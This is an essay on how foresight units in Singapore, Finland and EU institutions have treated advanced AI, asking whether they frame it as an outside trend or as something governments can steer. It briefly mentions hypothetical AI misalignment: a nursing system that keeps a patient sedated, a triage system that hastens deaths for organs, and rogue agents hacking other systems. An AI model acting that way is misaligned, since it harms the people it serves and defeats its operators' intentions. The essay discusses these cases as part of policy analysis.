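# How government foresight units have treated advanced AI

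## What foresight units do, and what it means to call AI a driver

A foresight unit is a government team that studies possible futures to inform present decisions, without claiming to predict which will happen. Most look ten or twenty years ahead. Singapore, Finland, Canada and the United Kingdom each have at least one, and the European Union has several. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that compares its members' policies, runs its own unit and advises governments on setting up theirs. These teams have written about artificial intelligence since about 2015, usually listing it under headings such as "drivers", "driving forces" or "megatrends". Those words suggest something that happens to a country and that its government can prepare for. Whether a government can also change it is a separate question, and the units have often assumed an answer without discussing it.

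The question of how to treat technology as a driver is older than foresight units' papers on AI. *Foresight in governments* (Dreyer and Stang, 2013) traces the profession to the Second World War, when American military planners began to study technological, demographic and political trends alongside the fighting. After the war, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US government had created, developed scenario building. Foresight also grew out of macroeconomic forecasting. Long-range economic models descend from Robert Solow's theory of growth, in which output depends on capital, labour and a technology term whose growth rate the modeller sets. Dreyer and Stang call technology in such models a "given" (economists say "exogenous"). They thought this a serious weakness, because a country's ability to adopt and create technology had been one of the main drivers of its growth.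 Japan in the 1970s and South Korea in the 1990s had made moving to more advanced technology a national priority. Both planned public research spending using a foresight method called the Delphi survey, which questions experts in repeated rounds until their opinions converge.

### What the units produce

*Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2022), a paper for the OECD, defines strategic foresight as a "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures" that is meant to help people make decisions. A foresight unit therefore considers several futures, while a treasury's forecasters publish a central projection that can later be compared with what happened. Looking further ahead does not turn forecasting into foresight. New Zealand's Treasury, for example, is still forecasting when it projects the public finances at least forty years ahead,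 as it is required to do (School of International Futures, *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world*, 2021).

Unlike regulators, which write and enforce rules, foresight units cannot compel anyone to act. They also differ from intelligence services, which collect information, much of it secret, about what particular states and groups are doing. Foresight units work mainly from open sources and conversations with experts, and they study conditions more than adversaries. The distinction between foresight and intelligence is less clear in the United States, where the best-known foresight series came out of the intelligence community.

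Foresight units use horizon scanning to search systematically for early signs of change. The Government Office for Science, in *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), calls some of these weak signals, meaning oddities that look like background noise until someone connects them with other information. The units use scans and statistics to compile lists of drivers, or driving forces, which they expect to shape the conditions in which a government will act. A megatrend is a large, slow change that is already under way and that the units expect to continue. Sitra, a Finnish public fund, adds in *Megatrends 2026* that megatrends are widely recognised, and asks what boundaries they set for the future.

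A scenario is an internally consistent story of one possible future. Analysts use scenarios to test plans, not to forecast, and often build a set of them from critical uncertainties, the factors they judge both very important and very uncertain. They can then stress-test a policy by checking how it would perform in each scenario. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures made its current set of *Driving Forces Cards* in 2021 for exercises like these. The set has 17 driving forces for the world of 2040 and five "wildcards", surprising events that would change everything if they happened.

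### Where the units sit

Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures is part of the Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office and serves the whole public service. According to the centre's *Who We Are*, futures work began as an experiment in the Ministry of Defence in the late 1980s, and the government founded the centre in 2009 to look into blind spots. The head of the civil service leads the Strategy Group, so few steps separate a futures paper from a senior decision-maker.

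Finland spreads the work more widely. The Prime Minister's Office co-ordinates foresight across the ministries, and in each electoral term the government sends Parliament a Report on the Future. Parliament's Committee for the Future then drafts the reply. The committee has 17 MPs, who choose their own topics, and its counterpart in the cabinet is the Prime Minister (Parliament of Finland, *Committee for the Future*). Unlike other committees, it does not usually handle legislation (Parliament of Finland, 2018). Sitra, which Parliament set up in 1967, answers to Parliament and manages its own money. Prítyi and colleagues say its mandate is to "support and challenge" the government, which sometimes means raising subjects that those in power would rather avoid.

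The European Commission has published a foresight report every year since 2020. These reports inform its annual work programmes, according to the Commission's *Strategic Foresight Reports*, and the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, plays a central part in preparing them. The European Parliament has a foresight unit in its research service and a separate panel of members for science and technology. The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS) is a network of nine EU institutions and bodies.

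The UK Government Office for Science advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its futures team also trains and supports civil servants in other departments. The Ministry of Defence has its own futures team, which, according to the OECD, is part of the ministry's think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre.

Policy Horizons Canada had more than forty staff when Prítyi and colleagues wrote. It reports to a committee of deputy ministers, Canada's most senior civil servants. The US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the intelligence agencies, began its *Global Trends* series in 1997. It timed the reports to give each incoming administration a view of the next twenty years. The OECD's foresight unit works in the Secretary-General's office.

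### Outside trends and steerable risks

Calling something a driver leaves open whether anyone can alter it. An outside trend is a driver whose course the authors take as given, so policy can only adapt to it. A steerable risk is a possible harm whose likelihood or size the authors think depends on what governments do.

Ageing is the standard example of an outside trend. The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Driving Forces Cards 2035*, an earlier deck, put the share of Singaporeans aged 65 and over at one in eight in 2015 and one in four by 2035. Everyone who will be 65 in 2035 was already 45 in 2015, and a baby boom would not add workers for about two decades. The card's questions are therefore whether the economy can adapt to a shrinking workforce and whether society can close the gap in care. That framing seems reasonable, but even ageing is only roughly "outside", because immigration changes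 the ratio of old to young. Another card in the deck raises foreign workers as a way to make up the numbers. *Who We Are* records that the Strategy Group, the part of government that lists ageing as a force of change, has also had an office for population policy, the National Population and Talent Division, since 2016.

River flooding, by contrast, combines an outside trend, the rain, with a steerable risk, the damage. A government cannot stop the rain, but it can decide whether builders put houses on the flood plain, how high the embankments stand, where the water may spread upstream and how early residents get a warning. Those decisions affect whether the same storm leaves a wet meadow or a ruined town.

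Over several decades, people can influence even rainfall, because greenhouse gas emissions affect it. In *Europe's choices for the decade ahead* (2026), the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change separates mitigation, which limits how far climate hazards escalate, from adaptation, which reduces the harm they do, and wants the EU to advance both together. The EU, with 27 countries, can plausibly claim some influence over the hazards, but a city-state like Singapore can claim very little. The climate card in Singapore's 2035 deck lists the country's pledge to cut the emissions intensity of its economy by 36% from 2005 levels by 2030, headed by a warning that carbon constraints may not avert the worst consequences.

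Whether a driver counts as external therefore depends on who is doing the analysis and how many years ahead they are looking. This is also true of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A new frontier model may be outside the Finnish government's control but closer to a policy choice for the US government, which has jurisdiction over several of the companies that build such models.

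ESPAS holds that foresight is more about shaping the future than predicting it. The British guide says both that futures work helps civil servants focus on the external context of policy and that the future can be shaped. These general statements can all be true, but they are not enough for a minister to decide whether AI is part of that context or something government can shape.

### Steering AI's development and steering its effects

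For AI, the distinction between a driver and its effects needs to be drawn more precisely, as one between steering development and steering effects. Steering development means influencing which AI systems companies and laboratories build and release. A government might require a licence to train the largest models, restrict exports of advanced chips, or fund one line of research rather than another. Steering effects means influencing how people use AI systems and what those systems do to a society. Governments have more familiar tools for this, such as retraining workers, limiting automated decisions in welfare offices, and imposing liability when a product injures someone.

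A document can be devoted entirely to steering AI's effects while treating its development as impossible to steer. Calling such a document fatalistic would be unfair, since it may recommend many actions, but it is not evidence that its writers thought their government could influence which systems are built. *Megatrends 2026* is a mild example. Sitra presents AI as one of four great changes, alongside an ageing population, and asks in the summary how Finns can learn to use AI and how AI will affect society. The opportunities it identifies are higher productivity and competitive advantage from applied AI. All of these concern AI's effects. Yet Sitra (2026) writes in its annual report of developments that Finns should prepare for and then "either strengthen or mitigate", so it does not regard trends in general as beyond influence.

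This distinction is not absolute, because a rule about what firms may sell in a market as large as the EU's governs use inside that market but may also change what developers elsewhere decide to build.

Analysts also have a methodological reason for listing AI among outside forces. In a stress test, they vary the policy and hold the surrounding world fixed, because the test would be circular if the policy could change the world it was being tested against. Dreyer and Stang distinguish exploratory foresight, which examines what is possible, from normative foresight, which examines the futures people want. Normative work starts from a choice, while exploratory work tends to treat its drivers as given, whatever analysts privately believe about them. A busy reader may mistake this working assumption for a finding about the world.

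### Four questions for reading a foresight document

Readers can learn little from the word "driver" about what the authors thought a government could do about AI, so they have to look for evidence in the surrounding text. Four questions help them find most of it.

1. Do the authors list AI among outside forces or among choices? The table of contents often answers this.
2. Does the outcome vary with the government's own action? Having several scenarios is not enough. If they differ only in what foreign powers and companies do, the government that commissioned them remains a spectator. A sample grid in the British guide mixes the two cases: one axis runs from open to closed nations, which London cannot settle alone, and the other asks whether the UK leads or follows in innovation, which British policy at least affects.
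3. Do they name an actor and a lever? "Society must ensure that AI is safe" names no one who could be late or negligent. "The health regulator should refuse approval to untested diagnostic software" names both.
4. Do they name severe harm? Many papers discuss lost jobs and biased decisions. Fewer, perhaps, discuss mass casualties or people losing control of AI systems, and without some harm on that scale a minister has little reason to look for levers over development.

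The Singaporean ageing card treats ageing as an outside trend on every count. It belongs to a deck of forces and gives a single path for the population. The actors in its questions are "society" and "the economy", and the worst harm it lists is slower growth. With AI, the results are more often mixed. A paper can describe a catastrophe vividly without naming anyone who might prevent it, or list a dozen ways to intervene in fairly small problems.

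This reading has limits because published papers may differ from private advice. Dreyer and Stang found that governments do not always publish their foresight work, and the British guide lists resources that only government staff can obtain. A unit may also leave out levers because of its remit. A team that lays out possibilities for other officials to act on has less reason to recommend a law than an independent fund whose job includes challenging ministers.

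Some of these documents also carry disclaimers. The British guide carries the words "This is not a statement of government policy". The Finnish government announced an analysis of 26 drivers of change in *Preparation of Report on the Future continues* (2024), adding that officials had done the work and that it did not reflect the official position of the government or its ministries. The Centre for Strategic Futures warns that the views on its cards may not be its own. These documents are good evidence of what government staff thought worth showing to decision-makers, but weaker evidence of what any government believed. Separate studies are needed to find out whether anyone acted on them.

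### AI from 2016 to 2026

Dates count for a lot in judging these papers, since a sentence about AI that was bold in 2016 could be stale by 2023.

- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beats the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.
- June 2017: Google researchers describe the transformer, the network design behind later language models.
- 2020: OpenAI's GPT-3 writes fluent prose from a short prompt, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of many proteins with near-laboratory accuracy.
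- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and general-purpose AI reaches the public. Singapore's 2040 deck is by then a year old.
- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.
- July 2025: experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad.
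- November 2026: the European Commission, in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the shocks Europe has witnessed, in the same sentence as Russian attacks, energy prices and wildfires.

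## Singapore: AI as a force in the operating environment

In 2016, Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures began a series of conversations on the ethics and governance of AI and included AI in a deck of driving forces. Its staff treat such forces as parts of the country's "operating environment", the conditions in which the government will have to work. Most of their writing on AI is about how Singapore should prepare for it. The main exception came from a 2018 workshop.

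### The small-state case for adapting

Companies in the United States and China build the leading AI systems, and neither their engineers nor their regulators answer to Singapore. Singapore's officials can therefore argue that they should anticipate changes and adjust to them quickly.

Parts of this argument appear across the publications of the Centre for Strategic Futures. In the 2019 tenth-anniversary issue of *Foresight*, Lee Hsien Loong, then Prime Minister, calls planning for the future "a vital skillset" for a small, open and globalised country. He pairs long-term thinking with the agility to change policy. His examples are large physical projects, such as moving the airport to Changi and reclaiming land from the sea. In *Foresight 2017*, Peter Ong, then head of the civil service, argued that smallness can even help, because a compact country can tackle a problem as one system.

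The strongest case for treating AI as a force in the operating environment starts from Singapore's limited influence over frontier developers. If Singapore required a licence to train frontier models, the rule would apply to almost nobody who trains them. If it set demanding conditions on their sale, a developer could skip a market of about six million people. Singapore also has a shrinking workforce and very little spare land, so it would lose a good deal by going without AI. Senior officials have limited time, and an hour spent on retraining workers or protecting hospitals from cyberattack will probably achieve more than an hour spent worrying about laboratories in California. Whether small states have so little leverage is disputed, but someone can find this case persuasive without believing that AI is harmless.

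Peter Ho, the Centre's senior adviser, gives another reason to be modest about steering in an essay in the 2019 issue. He recalls that officials in the 1960s feared the population, then 1.8 million, would reach an unmanageable five million by 2000. The government promoted small families from 1966 and launched its "Stop at Two" campaign in 1972. Within three years the birth rate fell from 23.1 to 17.7 per thousand people, below the target of 18. Ho thinks the policy overshot partly because it came ahead of changes that tend to lower birth rates anyway, such as better education and jobs for women. He concludes that governments should run pilots and be willing to reverse course.

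The example also supports a stronger conclusion, that a government can sometimes shape such a force as well as adapt to it. Officials in 2016 could only adapt to ageing, but ageing is partly a result of that campaign, in which their predecessors steered the same force too hard fifty years earlier.

Small states' heavy dependence on international rules weakens the case for adapting. The Centre for Strategic Futures acknowledges this dependence in the 2035 deck of driving forces, which describes a rules-based order as preserving room for small states to manoeuvre and reducing the risk that "might makes right". If Singapore values rules this much in other areas, it has a reason to want them for AI and to put some effort into getting them.

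### The "human substitution" card

The Centre for Strategic Futures published the 2035 deck on 15 December 2016, nine months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. More than 80 public officers from different agencies contributed to it. The officers put AI under "human substitution" rather than on a card of its own. They used that term for technologies that take over human jobs and roles because they are physically, mentally or socially superior.

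Every card has three parts. Under "where we are", the officers give this definition and three examples: autonomous vehicles that replace drivers, algorithms that replace lawyers, and AIs that replace friends and romantic partners.

Under "what we know", they expect AI's capabilities to keep rising and its costs to keep falling, because companies and governments are investing so much. Their evidence is IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that they say could already diagnose patients at least as accurately as human doctors, and that they expect to improve with further investment.

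Under "What we don't know", the officers ask whether AI will displace people higher up the value chain or replace them altogether, whether governments, unions and the wider society will push back, and which countries will have enough skilled people to keep up.

The officers thus treated the technology's progress as known and people's reactions to it as unknown. That makes AI's development an outside trend, since it continues at falling cost whatever Singapore does. The question about governments pushing back is odd in a deck made by and for a government, because the officers ask it as though it were about somebody else. They may have had foreign governments in mind, or they may have left the matter open on purpose, because the Centre designed the cards to start discussions in workshops.

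The worst harm the officers listed on the AI card is the loss of jobs. The format allowed for more severe harms, since they wrote on their card about the future of the internet that connecting ever more devices could lead to "catastrophic cyberspace breakdown".

On other cards, the officers present AI and automation as relief for a country short of land and workers, a view that is hopeful as well as passive. They expect Singapore to need fewer foreign workers if its companies can rely more on technology, and they suggest that automation could help ageing economies in general. On a card about digital corporations such as Google and Alibaba, they ask whether enough Singaporeans will learn to use AI for the country to attract such firms.

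### Inequality, inscrutability and ethics

The Centre devoted an essay to AI the following year. Hannah Chia's "Who's Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?", published in *Foresight 2017*, discusses three problems.

On inequality, Chia follows the historian Yuval Harari, who argues that people came to value equality when industrial economies and mass armies needed ordinary workers and soldiers. AI could remove that need. A few elite soldiers with advanced equipment might replace millions of conscripts, and machines might leave many workers without enough to do. Power would then pass to a new aristocracy of technology companies and their chief executives. Chia cites as an early sign that the world's five most valuable companies were all technology firms.

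Inscrutability had become a current concern because of deep learning, in which a program learns from large sets of examples and reaches conclusions that nobody can fully explain. Chia imagines a system that identifies patients at risk of cancer with 90% accuracy but can identify only half of the risk factors, and asks whether doctors should treat people without knowing why they are at risk. Chia asks the same about preventive action against people who a system predicts will commit violent crimes. Chia calls inscrutability "neither inevitable nor desirable", and researchers were already finding ways to see what the layers of a neural network do. Here, at least, the essay treats a property of AI systems themselves as something people could change, a possibility the officers behind the 2035 card had not considered.

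Chia's third problem is ethics. AlphaGo's developers had not foreseen one of its most famous moves against Lee Sedol, and a system capable of harm might also surprise its developers, raising the question of who would be responsible. Writing moral rules into the software would not solve the problem, because rules produce bad results when a machine applies them without regard to context. A nursing system built to protect life might keep a patient sedated to avoid the risk of the patient leaving the room. A triage system built to save as many people as possible might hasten the deaths of terminally ill patients to harvest their organs.

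These are examples of what AI researchers call misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or operators did not intend. Yet Chia writes that the idea that AI will outwit and control humans "must be a red herring", because all three problems are really about human values. This conclusion does not follow, since the sedated patient has already lost control to a machine in a small way, and Chia gives no reason to expect more capable machines to cause less trouble of this kind.

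Chia wants governments and AI companies to hold honest public discussions, so that distrust does not build up as it did over globalisation. The essay ends by claiming that societies decide their own futures, through governments and communities as well as companies, whereas on the 2035 card the technology simply arrives. But the decisions Chia has in mind are mostly about what people value and how far they will pursue equality, and Chia does not name a law or an agency that might act.

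### The 2018 workshop on risk and AI

From 5 to 7 September 2018, the Centre held a workshop with two research centres at the University of Cambridge: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Singaporean officials met academics and people from industry.

Leon Kong, Manoj Harjani and Lim Pei Shan wrote up the discussions for the 2019 issue of *Foresight*. They attribute some remarks to "a participant" and leave others unattributed. The unattributed remarks may reflect what the Centre itself thought, since its own authors wrote them, but those authors were summarising a meeting and may have been reporting the general view there.

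Much of the discussion of AI was about effects that were already visible or seemed close. The participants disagreed about whether AI would bring cheaper services to poor countries or widen inequality. One feared a "homogenisation of thought" as people everywhere came to use much the same systems. Another thought AI might take away people's sense of purpose, and pointed out that many young people who join terrorist groups are looking for meaning.

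Looking further ahead, the participants discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. They focused on how human-like it would be, and what that implied for its safety and for how people should treat it. One panellist believed that researchers would have to understand the human brain before they could build AGI, because the systems of the time only fitted data to an expected output. Another participant warned that goals alone would not make an AGI benign, because AGIs given only goals would become "savants" that put all their energy into a task without compromise. He wanted people to raise an AGI like a child, for about 15 years, before letting it act on its own. He added that an autonomous being would be a moral agent, so its makers could not treat it as a slave, although they would presumably have built it to serve them.

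The idea of a 15-year childhood was one person's opinion and gave officials little they could use. But it concerned how developers should build AI, a subject missing from the 2035 card.

An AI practitioner at the workshop observed that the people in the room did not represent machine-learning developers, who had technical concerns and gave little thought to ethics. The practitioner suggested translating the workshop's concerns into technical guides that developers could use.

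The authors' comments on domestic regulation are hard to reconcile with that advice. They note that countries stress different principles, and that the model governance framework from Singapore's media and technology regulator emphasised economic considerations. If companies handled AI badly, consumers might turn against it and slow its adoption. But industries have different priorities, so the authors want official guidance to stay simple. Many companies, they write, already hold themselves to standards above the legal minimum, and regulators could check that AI meets those standards instead of inventing new ones. They conclude: "Ideally, AI ethics would be largely self-regulatory." They attach no participant's name or role to this view. The arrangement would let a company reduce its obligations by lowering its own standards, and it would rely on the same developers who, according to the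 practitioner, rarely thought about ethics.

The paper expresses much more concern about relations between countries. It says that the growing rhetoric of a race for national dominance in AI "poses significant risks". It argues that governments that believe they are in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and less reason to work with other countries. They may also start to see competitors as enemies, which makes a real conflict more likely. The paper recommends stressing the global benefits of AI and of cooperation to help establish international norms. It accepts that nobody can impose norms, which grow out of shared interests and long deliberation.

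The participants were divided on whether this could work. Some pointed out that countries already share a range of norms. One replied that there is no international agreement on values even in matters such as human rights. Another observed that "East" and "West" often disagree, especially on regulating cyber conflict, but thought that Singapore "could and should" help a distinct viewpoint on AI cooperation to emerge between them. The idea of Singapore as a go-between comes from this one participant, and the authors do not adopt it as a recommendation.

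Another participant argued for adaptation. Responding to a worry about "tech colonialism", in which countries with weak AI industries come to depend on those with strong ones, this participant said it was too late to prevent this because the United States and China already dominated AI exports and almost certainly would continue to. The participant said other countries could now only try to keep control of their data.

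The warning about race rhetoric is the clearest departure from the adaptation view in the Centre's work on AI. It implies that the safety of AI systems, including those built abroad, depends on how governments behave and even on how they talk. The warning therefore concerns how to steer AI's development, although the method it proposes is weak and no particular government is responsible for using it. The Cambridge centres specialise in such dangers and may well have supplied the argument, but the Centre published it without attributing it to anyone else.

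The same authors favoured self-regulation at home. This is understandable, since a trading state that imports its AI would want the large powers to build it carefully and its own companies to adopt it without much delay.

### Risk clockspeed

Peter Ho raised a difficulty for the adaptation view in a speech on the nature of time, which the Centre printed in the same issue. Charles Fine, a professor of management at MIT, had used "clockspeed" to describe the pace of an industry. Others then coined "risk clockspeed", which Ho defines as the rate at which people get the information they need to understand and manage a risk. Ho counts AI and the "internet of things", the growing number of everyday devices online, as fast clockspeed risks because he sees too little time and information to understand and manage the dangers they could pose. He mentions the warnings of Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen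 Hawking but does not describe any particular danger.

The term is a little confusing, since by this definition information about a fast risk should arrive quickly. Ho seems to mean that the risk changes faster than officials can learn about it. For example, an official who spends eighteen months studying an AI model may finish after most users have moved to another. Ageing is the opposite, because officials can see it coming decades ahead.

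Ho observes that fast clockspeeds leave government and society little time to adapt. This is central to the small-state case, because reading the environment early and adjusting fast works only if there is enough time to act before the harm occurs. A government in this position can try to respond faster or try to slow what it is responding to, perhaps with the help of others. Ho takes the first course, asking only what new frameworks and skills governments need to manage such risks.

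The workshop authors also propose keeping resources in reserve as a way to adapt. They argue that people who manage risk cannot run on "lean optimisation models". They want governments to treat national risks like an investment portfolio and pay to prepare for crises that may never come. Governments can do this without predicting which AI system will cause trouble, or when. But it is expensive, and a minister may find it hard to defend spending on a disaster that has not happened.

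### The forces for 2040

The Centre for Strategic Futures produced its next set of 17 driving forces in 2021. In a paper on the set, it draws five themes from them: the merging of digital and physical life (which staff call the "Digireal"), the limits imposed by natural resources and climate, shifts in power, changing ties between countries, and the renegotiation of social values. AI appears by name in two of these themes.

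Under the "Digireal", AI powers the bots and avatars that people meet online. The Centre's staff expect people's relationships with them to become more personal, and mention children who discuss existential questions with assistants such as Apple's Siri. They also say that some people, for religious or other reasons, may struggle with the idea that an AI could be a person.

The other theme is physical limits. The staff report that the computing power needed to train large AI models grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 and was doubling every 3.4 months by the end of that period. They use the figure to show how much energy AI consumes, alongside an estimate that training a common large model releases nearly five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car. They then report calls for researchers to publish what their models cost to train and to develop more efficient ones.

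The 300,000-fold increase in computing also showed how hard companies were working to make AI more capable. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a product of that growth, the year before the Centre compiled its forces. A reader interested in what AI might soon be able to do could have taken the increase as an early warning, but the Centre's staff presented it as an environmental problem.

The annex sorts the forces into three clusters, according to whether they change the wider context, daily life or institutions. The descriptions of the clusters do not mention AI. The annex says that technology will give people new choices about reproduction, mental capacity and longevity, which sounds more like biotechnology than AI.

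The paper's discussion of power does cover governments' attempts to control technology companies. It describes China's crackdown on its internet giants and lists the European Union, South Korea, India, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States as places where competition authorities were becoming more active or already had a strong record. Singapore is not on the list. The Centre seems to have treated other countries' attempts to steer these companies as one more part of the environment to watch.

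A signed version of the paper, *A World Reaching Inflection Point* (Parkash, 2022), followed in January 2022. It argues that disruptive technologies may matter at least as much in the long run as the structural effects of COVID-19. The Centre's staff therefore thought technology could be important, but they spread AI across broader themes, where it was harder to see as a danger in its own right.

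Their method may have encouraged this. On the web page for the new cards, the Centre for Strategic Futures distinguishes "predetermined" driving forces, which are likely to stay stable and predictable, from "critical uncertainties", which could follow a range of paths. Because both labels describe how well analysts can foresee a force, a team could sort all 17 forces correctly without discussing whether a government could alter any of them.

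### Shaping the future and accepting uncertainty

The Centre for Strategic Futures still encourages officials to shape the future. It describes the purpose of Singapore's first scenario exercises, in the 1980s, as understanding shifts in the operating environment and acting "to proactively shape the future we would come to own". Its staff express the same ambition in *Thinking About Tomorrow*, a handbook for public servants that covers projects from as late as 2025. They define foresight as an ability that pushes people to take steps to "shape and prepare for what is coming", and suggest that one sign of success is that people feel empowered to shape the future in some way. In these basic definitions, they do not tell readers to assume little control over outcomes.

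The handbook teaches readers to accept uncertainty. It borrows a distinction from the economist Frank Knight, for whom a risk has a known or measurable probability and an uncertainty does not. The handbook says people can reduce risks, whereas uncertainty is "a feature of the world to accept". Accepting that AI's course is uncertain does not mean accepting whatever course it takes, just as a candidate who cannot know who will win an election can still campaign.

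Officials can talk of shaping the future while treating AI as an outside force because the future they hope to shape is mostly Singapore's own. In the same way, the government could transform the country's prospects by building an airport at Changi without having to change the course of world aviation.

"Preposterous Futures", a 2025 exercise included as a case study in the handbook, treats AI in the same way. A team at the Civil Service College asked senior managers and specialists how AI might disrupt training in the public service. The team collected five strategic questions from colleagues and built four deliberately extreme futures around different uses of AI. They exaggerated ideas such as highly personalised learning, the measurement of every skill, and AI systems that maintain the public memory. For each future, they described the daily work, the institution and the workforce, and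 invented characters with different attitudes to living there. They wanted to stop participants from imagining business as usual with some AI added.

The expected changes were larger than those on the 2035 card. In 2016, officers pictured AI replacing drivers and lawyers. By 2025, a college that trains civil servants was asking whether it would still be relevant. But the exercise still treated AI largely as an outside force to adapt to. In all four futures, AI has already transformed the world, and participants work out how the college should position itself. That is a reasonable task for a training college, which does not regulate AI. One exercise is also weak evidence about a whole government, especially one that had issued AI governance frameworks in 2019 and 2024 and national AI strategies in 2019 and 2023. However, the exercise includes nothing like the 2018 workshop's warning that a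 race between countries could make the technology itself less safe.

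## Finland: AI and the future of work

In 2017 a committee of Finnish MPs, replying to a government report on the future of work, wrote that politicians have a duty to steer technology rather than simply adapt to it. The committee took this position even though Finland has slightly fewer people than Singapore and, on its own, no more authority over American and Chinese AI companies.

### A report in every electoral term

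Many Finnish ministries took up foresight after a deep recession in the early 1990s. The Committee for the Future, which drafts Parliament's response to each government's Report on the Future, began as a temporary body in 1993 and became permanent in 2001, according to the School of International Futures. The ministries publish their own view of the years ahead shortly before an election, for parties to use when they negotiate the next government's programme.

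The latest round involved many politicians. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo presented the first part of the current report to a plenary session on 21 October 2025 (Parliament of Finland, *Punkt i protokollet PR 99/2025 rd*, 2025). More than a dozen other committees, from defence to education, had the chance to comment before the Committee for the Future replied in *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026).

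Parliament's answers end in resolutions that "require" the government to act, but these have less force than that word suggests. In December 2017 the MPs proposed requiring the government to examine how technology creates jobs. After the government published the next part, the MPs found that the subject still needed work and quoted their earlier resolution. Both answers are in the Committee for the Future's *Committee reports 2015–2018* (2018).

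### The 2017–2018 Report on the Future

Juha Sipilä's government devoted its whole report to changes in working life, which it called "perhaps the greatest challenge for Finland" in *Government report on the future, part 1*. It named familiar megatrends, such as globalisation and climate change, and described AI as perhaps the biggest force for change.

The experts who spoke to the Committee for the Future were not sure that anything exceptional was happening. One widely quoted estimate put 47% of American workers in occupations that computers were very likely to take over, and a similar estimate for Finland put the share at a third. But computers usually replace only some of the tasks in a job. Estimates that allowed for this came to 9% in the United States and 7% in Finland. Slightly more than 10% of Finnish jobs disappeared in a normal year, while employers created others. The share of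 employed Finns in permanent full-time jobs had fallen only slightly, from 64.2% in 1997 to 63.1% in 2016.

The MPs went further than their experts. They saw an "important ideological difference" between themselves and the government, which they thought treated technology as reducing work. They believed that technology creates work and wellbeing, and that faster investment would bring both sooner. This was a little unfair to the government, which had written that the world would not run out of work.

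The MPs also rejected determinism and wrote that decision-makers should use regulation to "steer technological development in a direction that increases people's wellbeing". Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures had not stated this duty so directly in its 2016 cards. Taken literally, the MPs' statement is about steering AI's development, but the laws they wanted to change covered tax, employment and social security. Those laws affect who gains and loses when a company installs an AI system, but have little effect on which systems companies build.

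The same is true of the 18 actions in the second part of the government's report, which the Prime Minister's Office published in October 2018. They included training vouchers for people over 35, the chance to study while receiving earnings-related unemployment benefit, clearer rules for platform companies and the use of AI to identify people's skills. Another was to remove barriers to automating tasks. The government was trying to steer towards faster adoption, in line with the aim of Finland's Artificial Intelligence Programme, launched in 2017, to make the country a leader in applying AI.

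### How the Committee ranked technologies

The MPs' confidence in technology rested partly on research they had commissioned. In 2012 the Committee asked Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi to study which emerging technologies might change society most. *Radical Technology Inquirer* (Linturi, Höyssä et al., 2022) explains how the 2018 version of the study's method worked.

Members of a large social media group posted news of technical advances, and the researchers selected 1,600 items. They sorted these into 100 "anticipated radical technologies", each defined by a problem that engineers had yet to solve. For example, "Easy 3D printing of parts" qualified because 3D printing worked but was not yet easy. The researchers graded each technology's maturity on a seven-level scale. At level one, a research team has shown that a breakthrough is possible in theory. Level four requires a working prototype,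 and by level seven competing products are on sale and demand is rising.

The researchers also divided society into 20 "value-producing networks", each built around a need such as passenger transport, health care or collective decision-making. For each network, they described the dominant way of meeting the need and a challenger that might exist alongside it by 2037. In passenger transport, for example, the challenger to private cars with drivers was a service using driverless vehicles. They scored the greatest effect each technology might have on each network, then ranked the technologies by score and maturity.

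AI has no single rank in the results, because the Committee for the Future treats it as a "basket" of technologies. Machine vision and speech recognition, AI that replaces human labour in places such as newsrooms and banks, and self-driving cars led the 2018 list. Emotion recognition and automatic interpreting were also in the top eight. These rankings look perceptive for a list drawn up two years before GPT-3. The MPs' own judgement was less reliable when they wrote that blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, might affect Finland's economy even more than AI.

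Linturi and colleagues treat technology and innovation as the drivers of change. They start from each challenger and identify policies that would enable it or prepare for it, although they also want governments to prevent harmful outcomes. The full study, *Societal transformation 2018–2037* (Linturi and Kuusi, 2019), set out to identify 100 legislative objectives that would make the technologies easier to adopt. A high rank indicated to MPs that a technology could change a great deal, and the accompanying advice was therefore mostly about allowing its adoption.

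The Committee has kept the method. For the newest edition, *Societal transformations 2026*, Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) used generative AI to help produce a new list of 100 technologies. The list comes with more than 2,000 pages of appendices, intended mainly for AI systems to read.

### The session with GPT-3

The Committee for the Future questioned GPT-3 at a meeting in spring 2021, which Parliament described in *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee* (2021). The Committee's experts had prepared two "personalities" for the model, called Muskie and Saara. MPs asked questions aloud and later by chat, and the experts typed them on a shared screen.

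Most of the questions concerned the United Nations' sustainable development goals for 2030. The MPs asked about the causes of poverty, unemployment, education, and what technology could do for poor countries. They wanted to see how the model handled difficult subjects and whether it could give arguments and counterarguments as human experts do. At the end they discussed AI as an opportunity and a threat. The chairman, Joakim Strand, called the meeting one of the most interesting ever.

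The Committee followed it with a project on conversational AI, *The status and uses of discursive AI*, which covered useful applications as well as deepfakes and AI systems posing as people on social media. In March 2022 the Committee published the dialogues word for word in a book, *AI solutions now and in the future*, along with an assessment of the threats and opportunities. So the MPs had seen what a language model could do about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out.

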